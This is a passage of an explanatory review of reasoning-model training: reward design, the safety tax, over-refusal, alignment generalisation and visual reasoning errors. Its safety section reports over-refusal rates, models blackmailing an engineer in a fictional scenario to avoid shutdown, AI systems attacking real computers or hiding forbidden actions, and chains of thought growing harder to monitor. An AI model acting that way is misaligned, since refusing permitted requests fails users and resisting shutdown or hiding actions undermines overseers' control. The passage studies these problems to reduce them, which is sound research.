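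Yu and colleagues tested two other remedies. One was a small amount of supervised training on good solutions before reinforcement learning. This raised both of their measures, which then kept rising. The other was adding the two measures to the reward, which also raised them, with the same accuracy as the ordinary reward and without needing worked solutions. A model might satisfy the first measure just by delaying its answer, so a person should still read some of the reasoning chains.

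*Co-rewarding* rewards a model when its answers to a question agree with its answers to a reworded version. In the example above, this led to the right answer with coherent steps, but a single case is weak evidence. The answers can also agree on a wrong answer, as they can in a majority vote.

With an answer key, a developer could reward the model only when it gets every wording of a question right, which targets its worst case instead of its average. But successes then become rare. If a model has an independent 50% chance of getting each of four wordings right, it gets all four right only 6% of the time. In groups of eight attempts, the share of groups with both successes and failures would fall from 99% to 40%. Such a reward makes more sense late in training, when the model already gets most wordings right.

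### Data, graders and tests

Training first requires a set of questions with reliable answers. Before training, a developer should run the model at least eight times on each question and set aside the questions it always gets right. If the model never gets a question right, the developer should check the answer key, then provide a worked solution or an easier version. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a lack of correct answers is a particular problem in subjects the model has rarely encountered. The set should include several answer formats and few questions whose answers are easy to guess.

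The grader should reject constant answers such as "0" and accept correct answers in unusual formats. A separate grader or an expert, not involved in training, should judge a sample of the rewarded solutions.

At least four kinds of test questions should stay out of the training data:

- New questions of the same kind, ideally written after the base model's training data ended.
- Reworded versions of one question, scored by whether the model gets all of them right.
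- Questions from other subjects or with other answer formats.
- Tasks the model could do before, to show whether it has forgotten anything.

The developer should run all of these several times on the model before and after training, and report pass@1, pass^k and pass@k. This need not cost much. The comparison in *What Broke & Why* cost about three dollars, and Oh and colleagues found that eight runs per task predicted well how much coverage a model would lose at 32 runs.

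| Sign | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises but the second grader's scores do not | The model is exploiting the grader | A corrected grader, and training again from an earlier version |
| Scores rise only on the training format | Narrow transfer | More varied subjects and answer formats |
| pass@1 rises but pass@k falls | The model is losing rare solutions | An earlier version, or a higher temperature on hard questions in training |
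| Cutting the chain short leaves the answer unchanged | The chain does little work | Harder questions, or worked solutions first |
| Most groups are all right or all wrong | The questions no longer teach anything | A new selection of questions |

A trained model also has to beat the untrained one at the same budget, for example when the untrained model's answer is chosen by majority vote over several runs. Training is a large one-time expense, while voting adds a cost to every question. Wen and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model on 32 processors for more than two weeks and reached only about 44%, while the published recipe had reported more than 50%. The training took over 10,000 processor-hours, or about $21,500 at an assumed $2 per hour. If voting took eight extra runs costing 8 cents per question and gave the same accuracy, training would pay for itself after about 270,000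 questions.

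## Training for safety without losing reasoning accuracy

Developers also train models to behave safely, often after training them to reason. A safe model declines requests that would lead to serious harm, recognises what a user is trying to do, and stays within its instructions when it works as an agent. All of this takes reasoning. For example, the model has to work out that someone asking how to kill a frozen program needs ordinary help, and that a polite request for a business letter may be part of a fraud.

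Safety training can make such judgements more dependable, but it has two common side effects. One is the safety tax, a loss of reasoning accuracy on other tasks, such as mathematics. The other is over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request as if it were harmful. A test made up entirely of harmful requests would detect neither, since a model that declined everything would get a perfect score.

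### How large the safety tax can be

Learning to reason does not make a model safe. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed work up to June 2025 and concluded that leading reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as other models.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much reasoning accuracy a model loses when it is fine-tuned to restore its safety. They trained s1.1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with model responses. One version used their own dataset, DirectRefusal, in which the same brief piece of reasoning comes before every short refusal. The other used SafeChain, in which a long chain of thought comes before each answer. They then tested the models on three reasoning tests and 1,000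 new harmful requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after reasoned refusals | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

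Training the model on short refusals removed nearly all the harmful answers but left it less accurate than before it was trained to reason. This safety training took ten minutes on eight processors. Training on refusals that included reasoning removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points.

Results for two other models were broadly similar. After training on reasoned refusals, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered only two fewer of the 198 GPQA questions correctly, but the share of its answers that were harmful fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A model called LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer.

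*SafeChain* had reported the opposite result, that training on its data made models safer and also raised accuracy on some reasoning tests. The SafeChain dataset has about 40,000 examples, whereas Huang and colleagues used 1,000, all of them harmful requests. In an independent test, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model responded safely to 52% of harmful requests before SafeChain training and 59% after it. This suggests that the training changes behaviour only slightly, so it may also have little effect on reasoning.

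The drop after short refusals is far too large to be chance, since the model solved 214 fewer of the 500 MATH-500 problems. The drop after reasoned refusals is less certain, because a third of the average comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems, and the fall there from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems. Huang and colleagues also used only supervised training, on three models built from the same base. DirectRefusal taught the model both to refuse and to think briefly, so the experiment can't show which lowered accuracy.

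Other training data has reduced accuracy less. Sun and colleagues tested STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 examples of reasoning from written safety policies. Training on it lowered average accuracy on five tests by 2.5 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 4.0 for one with 7 billion and 4.7 for one with 14 billion.

### Reasoning from written principles

A model that has only seen refusals has to guess what the refused requests had in common. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches the model the text of the safety policy and how to apply it:

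1. A model receives a request together with the relevant policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers.
2. A judge model that can read the policy scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. The developers remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the rest, so it learns to recall the policy by itself.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from a judge that can read the policy.

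OpenAI reported that its o1 models resisted manipulation better and also declined fewer harmless requests. STAR-1 applies a similar idea to smaller open-weight models.

### Matching the data to the model

Safety examples usually come from another model, so fine-tuning on them teaches a model an unfamiliar style of reasoning along with the refusals. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether this mismatch causes the loss of reasoning accuracy. Before safety training, they had the model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words, then fine-tuned it on the resulting examples. They kept the original text when a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task.

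Before the training, s1.1-7B had an average accuracy of 57.8% and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests. R1-ACT, in the table below, is a dataset whose examples state whether a request is harmful before answering it.

| Training data | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, model's own wording | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, model's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
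| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the examples recovered much of the lost accuracy, but safety training still lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points. In another experiment with 600 DirectRefusal examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. The method also helped s1.1-32B, whose average accuracy was 68.4% before safety training, 47.0% after training on the original examples and 60.1% after training on the rewritten ones. However, its rate of safe responses to manipulative requests was 9.6 points lower with the rewritten examples.

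These results support the style explanation, but Xie and colleagues limited the chain of thought and answer to 5,000 tokens combined, which may have distorted them. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 57.4%, which suggests that the limit cut off many of s1.1-7B's answers. The study also isn't an independent replication of the safety tax, because Tiansheng Huang, lead author of *Safety Tax*, worked on both.

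The safety scores also depend on the test. After R1-ACT training, the model gave safe answers 98.4% of the time on three tests but harmful answers 40% of the time on a fourth, the one that Huang and colleagues had used. The fourth test uses a broad definition of harm; for example, Huang and colleagues treat a question asking for a Spanish swear word as harmful.

### Changing fewer parameters

Developers can also limit how much safety training changes the model. One common method, QLoRA, freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Xie and colleagues got their best result by combining QLoRA with their rewritten examples. The model's accuracy was 59.2%, slightly higher than before safety training, and 98.7% of its answers were safe.

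It is unclear how much of this came from QLoRA. With the original examples, QLoRA did not change the scores on three safety tests at all, so the model seems to have learned almost nothing in that run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also a fifth of the rate in the full fine-tuning.

Another method, RPSA, freezes only the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It identifies them using Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in each parameter affects the model's output probabilities.

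### Mixed data and a safety threshold

A simple way to preserve reasoning accuracy during safety training is mixed-data training, in which each batch contains reasoning problems and harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The developer must choose how much weight to give safety, since too little leaves the model producing harmful answers and too much reduces accuracy for unnecessary safety gains.

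Constrained optimisation replaces the fixed weight with a threshold. The developer asks for the highest reasoning score at which the rate of harmful answers, h, stays at or below a limit, h_max. Training adjusts the safety weight w after each round:

w ← max(0, w + a(h − h_max)),

where a sets how fast the weight changes. Suppose the limit is 2% and a is 10. If 5% of answers are harmful, the weight rises by 0.3, and if only 1% are, it falls by 0.1. Training therefore pushes hard on safety only until the model reaches the limit.

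*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Josef Dai and colleagues, applied this idea to ordinary chat models. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues included it in their comparisons, so they provide no evidence of how much accuracy it would preserve in a reasoning model. The threshold applies only to the harm that the grader detects in the training requests.

### Removing the conflict between two gradients

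Sun and colleagues developed SAVeR², which works on each training step. Training lowers a loss, a number that is higher when the model does worse. The gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

Let g_r be the gradient of the reasoning loss, g_s the gradient of the safety loss, and η the step size. A safety step changes the parameters by −ηg_s, which changes the reasoning loss by approximately

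−η⟨g_s, g_r⟩.

The brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching components of two vectors and adds up the results. The safety step also improves reasoning if the inner product is positive, but raises the reasoning loss if it is negative, an effect called the safety tax.

When the two gradients conflict, SAVeR² replaces g_s with the nearest vector g̃ that does not conflict with g_r. The shortest way to get there is to add a multiple of g_r:

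g̃ = g_s + λg_r.

The smallest λ that removes the conflict makes the inner product of g̃ and g_r exactly zero:

⟨g_s, g_r⟩ + λ‖g_r‖² = 0, so λ = −⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²,

where ‖g_r‖² is the squared length of g_r. This replacement is called a projection.

Suppose the reasoning gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is −0.6, so they conflict. The squared length of the reasoning gradient is 1, so λ is 0.6, and

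g̃ = (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8).

With a step size of 0.01, the original safety step would have raised the reasoning loss by about 0.006. The projected step leaves the reasoning loss unchanged, to a first approximation, but reduces the safety loss by about 0.0064 instead of 0.01.

#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is first-order only, meaning that it treats the loss as a straight slope. Real losses curve, so even a projected step can do some harm. Sun and colleagues prove that the total rise in the reasoning loss is at most

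(L / 2) × Σ η²‖d‖²,

where d is the full update at each step, Σ adds up all the steps, and L limits how sharply the loss curves. If L were 1 in the example and the update contained only the projected safety gradient, each step could raise the reasoning loss by at most 0.000032. Over 160 such steps, that is about 0.005, compared with about 0.96 if every step had the original conflict. But nobody knows L for a real language model, so the formula can't predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

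The protection also covers only the reasoning problems that SAVeR² uses to compute g_r. To keep more of the safety gradient, the method first discards the problems that conflict most with that gradient. This may leave less protection for the skills that safety training is most likely to damage.

### What SAVeR² achieved

Before the projected updates begin, a short round of supervised training on 100 prompts teaches the model to assess a request before answering. The model then trains with GRPO on a mixture of safety and reasoning tasks. For harmful requests, GPT-4o scores the output on whether the reasoning assesses the request, whether the response contains anything harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers safe and useful advice.

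| Model size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Safety score before | Safety score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% | 47.4% | 31.0% | 82.7% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 92.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% | 60.8% | 94.3% |

Average accuracy across five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge barely changed, but the 7-billion-parameter model did clearly worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 programming problems. Its score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, which is ten fewer problems solved.

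The projection seems to contribute little. Without it, the same model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on MATH-500 and solved two fewer programming problems, differences that could be due to chance. Leaving out the reasoning problems lowered the MATH-500 score by a similar amount, and the model solved six fewer programming problems. Most of the advantage over the short refusals in *Safety Tax* therefore probably comes from other parts of the method, such as training on the model's own responses.

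Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on 1,024 processors. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 1.3 points. On a benchmark that covers the reasoning as well as the answer, the share of cases in which the model correctly identified the risk in a single run rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and the share in which it did so in every one of several runs rose from 16.2% to 53.6%. This is good evidence that safety training can make judgements more consistent, although the training had rewarded this same kind of written risk assessment.

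### The cost of over-refusal

A model can get high safety scores by refusing too many requests. Sun and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. RealSafe-R1, in the table below, is another model trained on reasoned refusals.

| Training | Harmless requests declined | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
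| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.0% |

Adding harmless examples to the training halved SAVeR²'s over-refusal rate, but it was still nearly five times the rate before safety training. The accuracy and safety scores reported for SAVeR² appear to come from the version trained without harmless examples, because they match that version's scores. If so, the model with the high safety score declined almost half of the harmless test requests, and the accuracy of the version that declined fewer is unknown.

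Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests and 2,000 harmless ones that resemble them. At the rates in the table, SAVeR² without harmless examples would answer one harmful request unsafely and decline 953 harmless ones. With harmless examples, it would answer four unsafely and decline 447. Which version is better depends on how much damage the three additional unsafe answers could do.

Teaching a model to refuse is easier than teaching it to refuse only harmful requests. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on ten DirectRefusal examples, and safe answers rose from 38.3% to 89.3%. But the model also refused 48% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from none. Including harmless requests in the training data can reduce this over-refusal. Fine-tuning on the full R1-ACT dataset, which contains both harmful and harmless requests, led to 19% over-refusal, compared with 56% for ten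 of its harmful examples.

### Does safety training generalise?

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so safety training is useful only if it carries over to new ones. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had safety-trained its Claude 4 models almost entirely on ordinary conversations, without the tools that an agent uses.

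*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to fix misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4. The model originally misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three kinds of scenario.

| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour and the reasons for it | 30 million tokens | 3% |
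| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data is the most interesting because it differs so much from the test. In the advice conversations, the user has the dilemma and the model only discusses it, whereas in the test the model itself has to act. Training on this data also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test improved the test score without a similar improvement on the audit, so the test became a worse guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

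The quality of the explanations made a large difference. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to follow Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

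Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training a model on documents describing how it should behave can change what it learns from later examples. Two models with identical safety fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions.

OpenAI had less success with a related method, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well in fictional scenarios, a second copy on documents about AIs that behaved badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks.

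The copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In conversations, the good and bad examples had similar effects, and in agent tasks the three copies behaved about equally well on average. Their scores on science and programming tests were also similar, so the documents had no noticeable safety tax. The documents were different from Anthropic's, and OpenAI deliberately left out the safety training that would normally follow, so this is not a failed replication of Anthropic's results.

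A later Anthropic assessment, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is more pessimistic than *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

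The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training generalised well and another poorly, but they used a limited set of tests and mostly older models. Lindsey offers a general judgement based on broader and more recent experience, but no comparable experiment. Training on reasons therefore seems a better choice than training on examples alone, and each new model needs its own tests on unfamiliar situations.

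Lindsey raises a further problem for methods that reward safe reasoning. If more of a model's reasoning is unwritten, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence that its judgement is sound. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

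Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor OpenAI measured how much reasoning accuracy a frontier model loses during its complete safety training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence that safety and ability can improve together. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods that would reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery, while largely preserving general ability. The agents scored each method on safety tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers.

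### Tests before and after safety training

A developer should run the same tests before and after safety training, with identical prompts, token limits and graders:

1. **Reasoning.** Use the same kinds of held-out questions and repeated runs as for reasoning training, and report each subject separately. Record the length of the chains and the number of cut-off answers.
2. **Harmful requests.** Use direct requests, reworded ones and attempts at manipulation, from sources that did not supply the training data. Report how often the model is safe in every run as well as on average.
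3. **Harmless requests that look harmful.** Include ordinary requests from the model's real users, because test sets exaggerate how common the difficult cases are.
4. **Agent tasks.** Check whether the model stays within its instructions and permissions when it has tools, in situations unlike the training examples.

Comparing a model's answers to each question before and after safety training makes a small loss of accuracy easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, 30 answers change from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 4 percentage points. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 500 comparisons.

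If a model reasons less accurately after safety training, a control run helps to identify the cause. The developer fine-tunes another copy of the original model on the same number of harmless examples, with answers of similar length and style. If this copy loses as much accuracy, the format of the data probably caused the loss, rather than the safety content.

| Sign | Likely problem | What to try |
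|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls and the chains become much shorter | The model has learned to think briefly about everything | Reasoned examples in the model's own style, mixed with reasoning problems |
| Accuracy falls in one subject only | The training mix does not protect that subject | Problems from that subject in the mix |
| Refusals rise on harmful and harmless requests alike | The model reacts to the topic or wording instead of the intent | Harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones |
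| Safety improves on tests like the training data but not on others | Narrow generalisation | Explanations of the reasons, and more varied situations |
| The model is safe in conversation but not with tools | The safety data contains too few agent tasks | Training examples with tools and varied instructions |

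## Making reasoning about images reliable

A model that reasons about a picture can reason correctly and still give a wrong answer because it misread the picture. Vision remains a weak point of the best models. Visual errors accounted for nearly three quarters of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam.

### How an image becomes tokens

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Reasoning*, describe three parts of a typical vision-language model: an image encoder, a language model and a module that connects them. They work in sequence:

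1. The encoder divides the image into small squares, or patches, and turns each into a list of numbers.
2. The connecting module converts these lists into visual tokens, which the language model can process alongside words.
3. The software joins the visual tokens and the question into one sequence, and the language model continues it one token at a time.

If the encoder cuts an image of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels into 28-pixel squares, the model receives 1,600 visual tokens. A 56-by-56-pixel price tag covers only about four of them, which may be too few to preserve its digits.

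The model usually encodes the image only once. *CoRGI* (Yi and Shang, 2026) calls the result a "single-look bias". Later reasoning steps can still attend to the visual tokens, but they contain only what the encoder recorded at the start.

### Errors of seeing and errors of inference

A perception error is a false statement about the image, such as a wrong count or a misread label, while an inference error is a wrong conclusion drawn from what the model perceived. To help distinguish them, researchers can replace the image with a correct description, change one detail in the image, or remove the image.

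Suppose a photograph shows seven eggs in a carton with two rows of five places. The question is: "This carton contains seven eggs. How many more would fit?" The correct answer is 3. Three invented models all get it wrong:

| Input | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph, 10 places | 3 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
| Description: "two rows of five places" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
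| Altered photograph, 8 places | 1 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| No image | Can't tell | 5 | Can't tell | Can't tell |

Model A subtracts correctly but treats every carton as holding 12 eggs, so its answer is 5 whatever the photograph shows. Model B uses the photograph but counts one place too many each time. Model C counts correctly but adds instead of subtracting. A sharper image might help model B but would not help model C.

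The description should leave the inference to the model. For example, it could say "two rows of five places" and let the model do the calculation, but "three places are empty" would give away the answer. A person should check that the altered image has a clear new answer, and the model should be run several times on each version.

Published results suggest that perception errors are common. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models did much better at visual reasoning when given more accurate and structured descriptions. *Diagnosing Visual Reasoning* (Bi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines the failed solutions of QVQ, a 72-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model's logic was often sound, and its errors often came from misreading a number or a detail when it returned to the image.

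### Altering one detail

*VFaith* (Yu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applied the second change to more than 600 multiple-choice and short-answer questions. An image editor altered a detail that decided the answer, for example by replacing Rio de Janeiro's statue of Christ with the Statue of Liberty. People checked that the original answer was now wrong and another was right.

| Model | Right on original images | Right on altered images | New errors that repeated the old answer |
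|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.0% | 82.8% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 75.6% | 87% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.6% | 72.9% | 73% |
| InternVL3-78B | 78.3% | 60.4% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.6% | 60.2% | 69% |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 72.0% | 65.7% | 84% |

All 17 models in the study lost accuracy. The last column covers questions that a model got right before the change and wrong after it. On a question with four options, a random error would repeat the old answer about a third of the time, so the models were clearly repeating it more often than chance would predict. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised similar questions in training. However, a model that failed to detect the edit would also repeat the old answer, and the ratio can't distinguish between these two explanations.

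The losses depended on the kind of question. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 13 points on everyday scenes but gained 3 on questions about text in the image.

In a separate test, models had to recognise the altered details in 91 images. The best score was 50.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.8%, which is surprisingly low given its 82.8% on the main questions, since a model that missed the decisive detail should have got those wrong too. The recognition questions may be harder because every option plausibly describes the scene before or after the edit.

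### Right answers with ungrounded steps

Visual grounding means tying statements in the chain of thought to what the image shows. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) measures it step by step. A judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, first described the image, then divided each chain into steps, marked the steps that made a claim about the image, and labeled each of those claims true or false. The unfaithful perception rate is the share of the marked steps whose claims were false.

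Four reasoning models with 7 billion parameters gave these results on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about visual details:

| Model | False claims about the image | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | 11.8% | 50.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| MM-Eureka | 6.9% | 30.7% |

The model that made the most false claims also gave the most correct answers, and the model that made the fewest false claims gave the fewest correct answers. Accuracy on a visual test is therefore a poor guide to whether the written steps describe the picture. Some of these answers may not have depended on the steps, just as some reasoning chains in text problems don't affect the answer.

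The judge matched two human annotators closely on how many steps concerned the image (a correlation of 0.93) but less well on how many were false (0.69). Both annotators were co-authors of the study. Small differences in the rate, such as the one between Ocean-R1 and ThinkLite-VL, mean little.

### Why long chains can drift from the image

As a reasoning chain grows, attention spreads over more tokens, which leaves less for the image. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,600 visual tokens and a 100-token question, 94% would go to the image. After 6,000 tokens of reasoning, only 21% would. Real attention is far from even, but text still makes up a growing share of the context. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) compares this to the difficulty language models have retrieving facts from long documents.

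As the image loses influence, the model can rely more on which words usually appear together. A reasoning chain that has mentioned a kitchen and a table makes "chair" a likely next word whether or not the photograph contains one. If the model mentions a chair that isn't in the photograph, researchers call the invented detail a hallucination.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-VL models they came from. On five perception tests, the reasoning models hallucinated more, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. They also gave less attention to visual tokens. On four of the tests, reinforcement learning alone did less damage than supervised training followed by reinforcement learning.

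Liu and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning chains by recording the average difference in internal activity between long and short chains, then adding or subtracting a multiple of it while the model was writing. Accuracy generally rose and then fell as the chains grew, peaking at shorter lengths on perception than on mathematics. Turning reasoning off with an empty chain also lowered accuracy on both. All the chains were short by current standards, at most about 600 tokens.

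But training a model to reason evidently doesn't have to weaken its perception. In the VFaith test, VLAA-Thinker-7B, a reasoning model trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, beat the original on both the unaltered and the altered images. It also scored 31.9% at recognising altered details, compared with 16.5% for the original.

Models also tend to produce longer reasoning chains on harder questions, where they make more errors at any length. In tests by Bi and colleagues, QVQ's accuracy fell beyond about 2,000 tokens, and its longest chains were on the harder questions. Part of the decline in one of their graphs came from a 4,000-token limit, because answers cut off by the limit were counted as wrong.

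#### Where hallucinations arise

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, examined which reasoning steps contain invented details. They asked R1-Onevision-7B to describe images in detail and divided its reasoning into ordinary steps and associative ones, in which the model moves from what it sees to what might go with it. GPT-5 proposed the labels and three graduate students checked them. The hallucination rate was about five times higher in the associative steps.

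The labels may be partly circular, because a step that mentions something absent from the picture is easy to classify as association. Still, the finding suggests that a remedy can target a few steps instead of the whole chain.

Invented details also carried over into the answer. Responses with more hallucinations in the reasoning had more in the answer, with a correlation above 0.96. As the model wrote its answer, the image received less than 4% of the attention divided between the image and the reasoning.

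#### The opposite failure

Some models lean on the image and ignore their own reasoning. Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa (2025), in *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, had Gemma-3-12B write a chain for each question in GQA, a set of questions about photographs. They then swapped in chains written for other images:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image only | 45.3% |
| Image and the model's own chain | 41.8% |
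| Image and a chain about another image | 41.8% |
| Own chain, no image | 37.9% |
| Chain about another image, no image | 16.2% |

When the image was present, the content of the chain made no difference. The last two rows show that the model could use the chain, but it did so only when the image was absent.

The contrast may arise because Yamaguchi and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to write a short reasoning chain in one call and an answer in another, while R1-Onevision was trained to reason at length before answering. A developer can find out which failure a system has by swapping the chain and altering the image. Attention weights are weaker evidence, since a model may need to attend to the image only briefly, or may attend to it and still misread it.

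### Returning to the image

If the image has less influence on the model as the text grows, the system can reintroduce it. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes several ways to do this. TVC brings the image back at critical stages of the reasoning and drops redundant visual tokens. MINT-CoT selects visual tokens to insert between the steps of the text. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing* instead stores visual evidence in a compact memory and inserts a few tokens from it as needed.

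Showing a 1,600-token image four more times adds 6,400 tokens to process. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, warn that the interruptions may also break up the reasoning. *Beyond Static Visual Tokens* (2026) raises the more basic objection that these methods return to the same fixed patches without working out where to look next. Showing the same tokens again can help the model use a detail they already contain, but it can't recover a price tag that the encoder blurred.

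### Cropping and zooming

Cropping addresses that loss. If the system cuts out a 280-by-280-pixel region and enlarges it to 1,120 by 1,120, the price tag that covered four patches now covers 64. Cropping helps most when the original file has more detail than the model's first view did.

CoRGI describes the relevant part of the image for each step of a reasoning chain. On VCR, a set of questions about film scenes, it scored 63.3% using only the relevant region and 62.0% using the whole image. On two sets of exam-style questions, cropping added 0.1 and 0.3 points. These gains are small, but the tests did not focus on tiny details, where cropping should matter most.

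Finding the right region is another source of error. Uppaal and colleagues tried giving their judge the coordinates of objects in the image, but dropped the idea because the program that located the objects made too many mistakes. A crop can also remove context, so someone counting a crowd from several crops may count the people at the edges twice.

Cropping doesn't stop a model from hallucinating. PixelReasoner-7B crops images as it reasons, but its hallucination rate in Ma and colleagues' descriptions was 22.0%, close to the 23.2% of R1-Onevision, which reasons only in text.

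### Specialised vision tools

A reasoning model can use tools to read an image for it. Bi and colleagues built an agent in which QwQ, a text-only reasoning model, calls a text-recognition program, a captioning model, a Python interpreter, and a model that answers questions about the image. In one example, the agent reads a table of traffic speeds and densities, then fits a curve to the numbers in Python.

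| System | MMMU (university-level questions) | MathVista (visual mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | 58.6% | 68.2% |
| Agent with all tools | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Without text reading | 62.1% | 66.7% |
| Without Python | 65.4% | 70.3% |
| Without going back to revise earlier steps | 60.8% | 69.5% |

Text reading mattered most on MathVista, where the agent without it did worse than the plain model. In samples of wrong answers, the share caused by misread text fell from 38% to 19%, while the share caused by spatial mistakes fell only from 22% to 15%.

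The improvement over Qwen2.5-VL-7B overstates what the tools contributed, because the agent also had a separate reasoning model. The rows with one component removed give a better estimate. The agent also depends on accurate output from the tools. QwQ can't see the image, so it can't check the text reader's digits against it.

### Checking each step against the image

A system can also let the model finish its chain and then compare the steps with the picture. CoRGI does this in four stages:

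1. The model writes a chain of thought.
2. A small classifier decides which steps depend on the image.
3. For each of these, a detector finds the relevant region and a vision-language model describes what is there.
4. The model reads the question, its chain and the descriptions, and gives a final answer.

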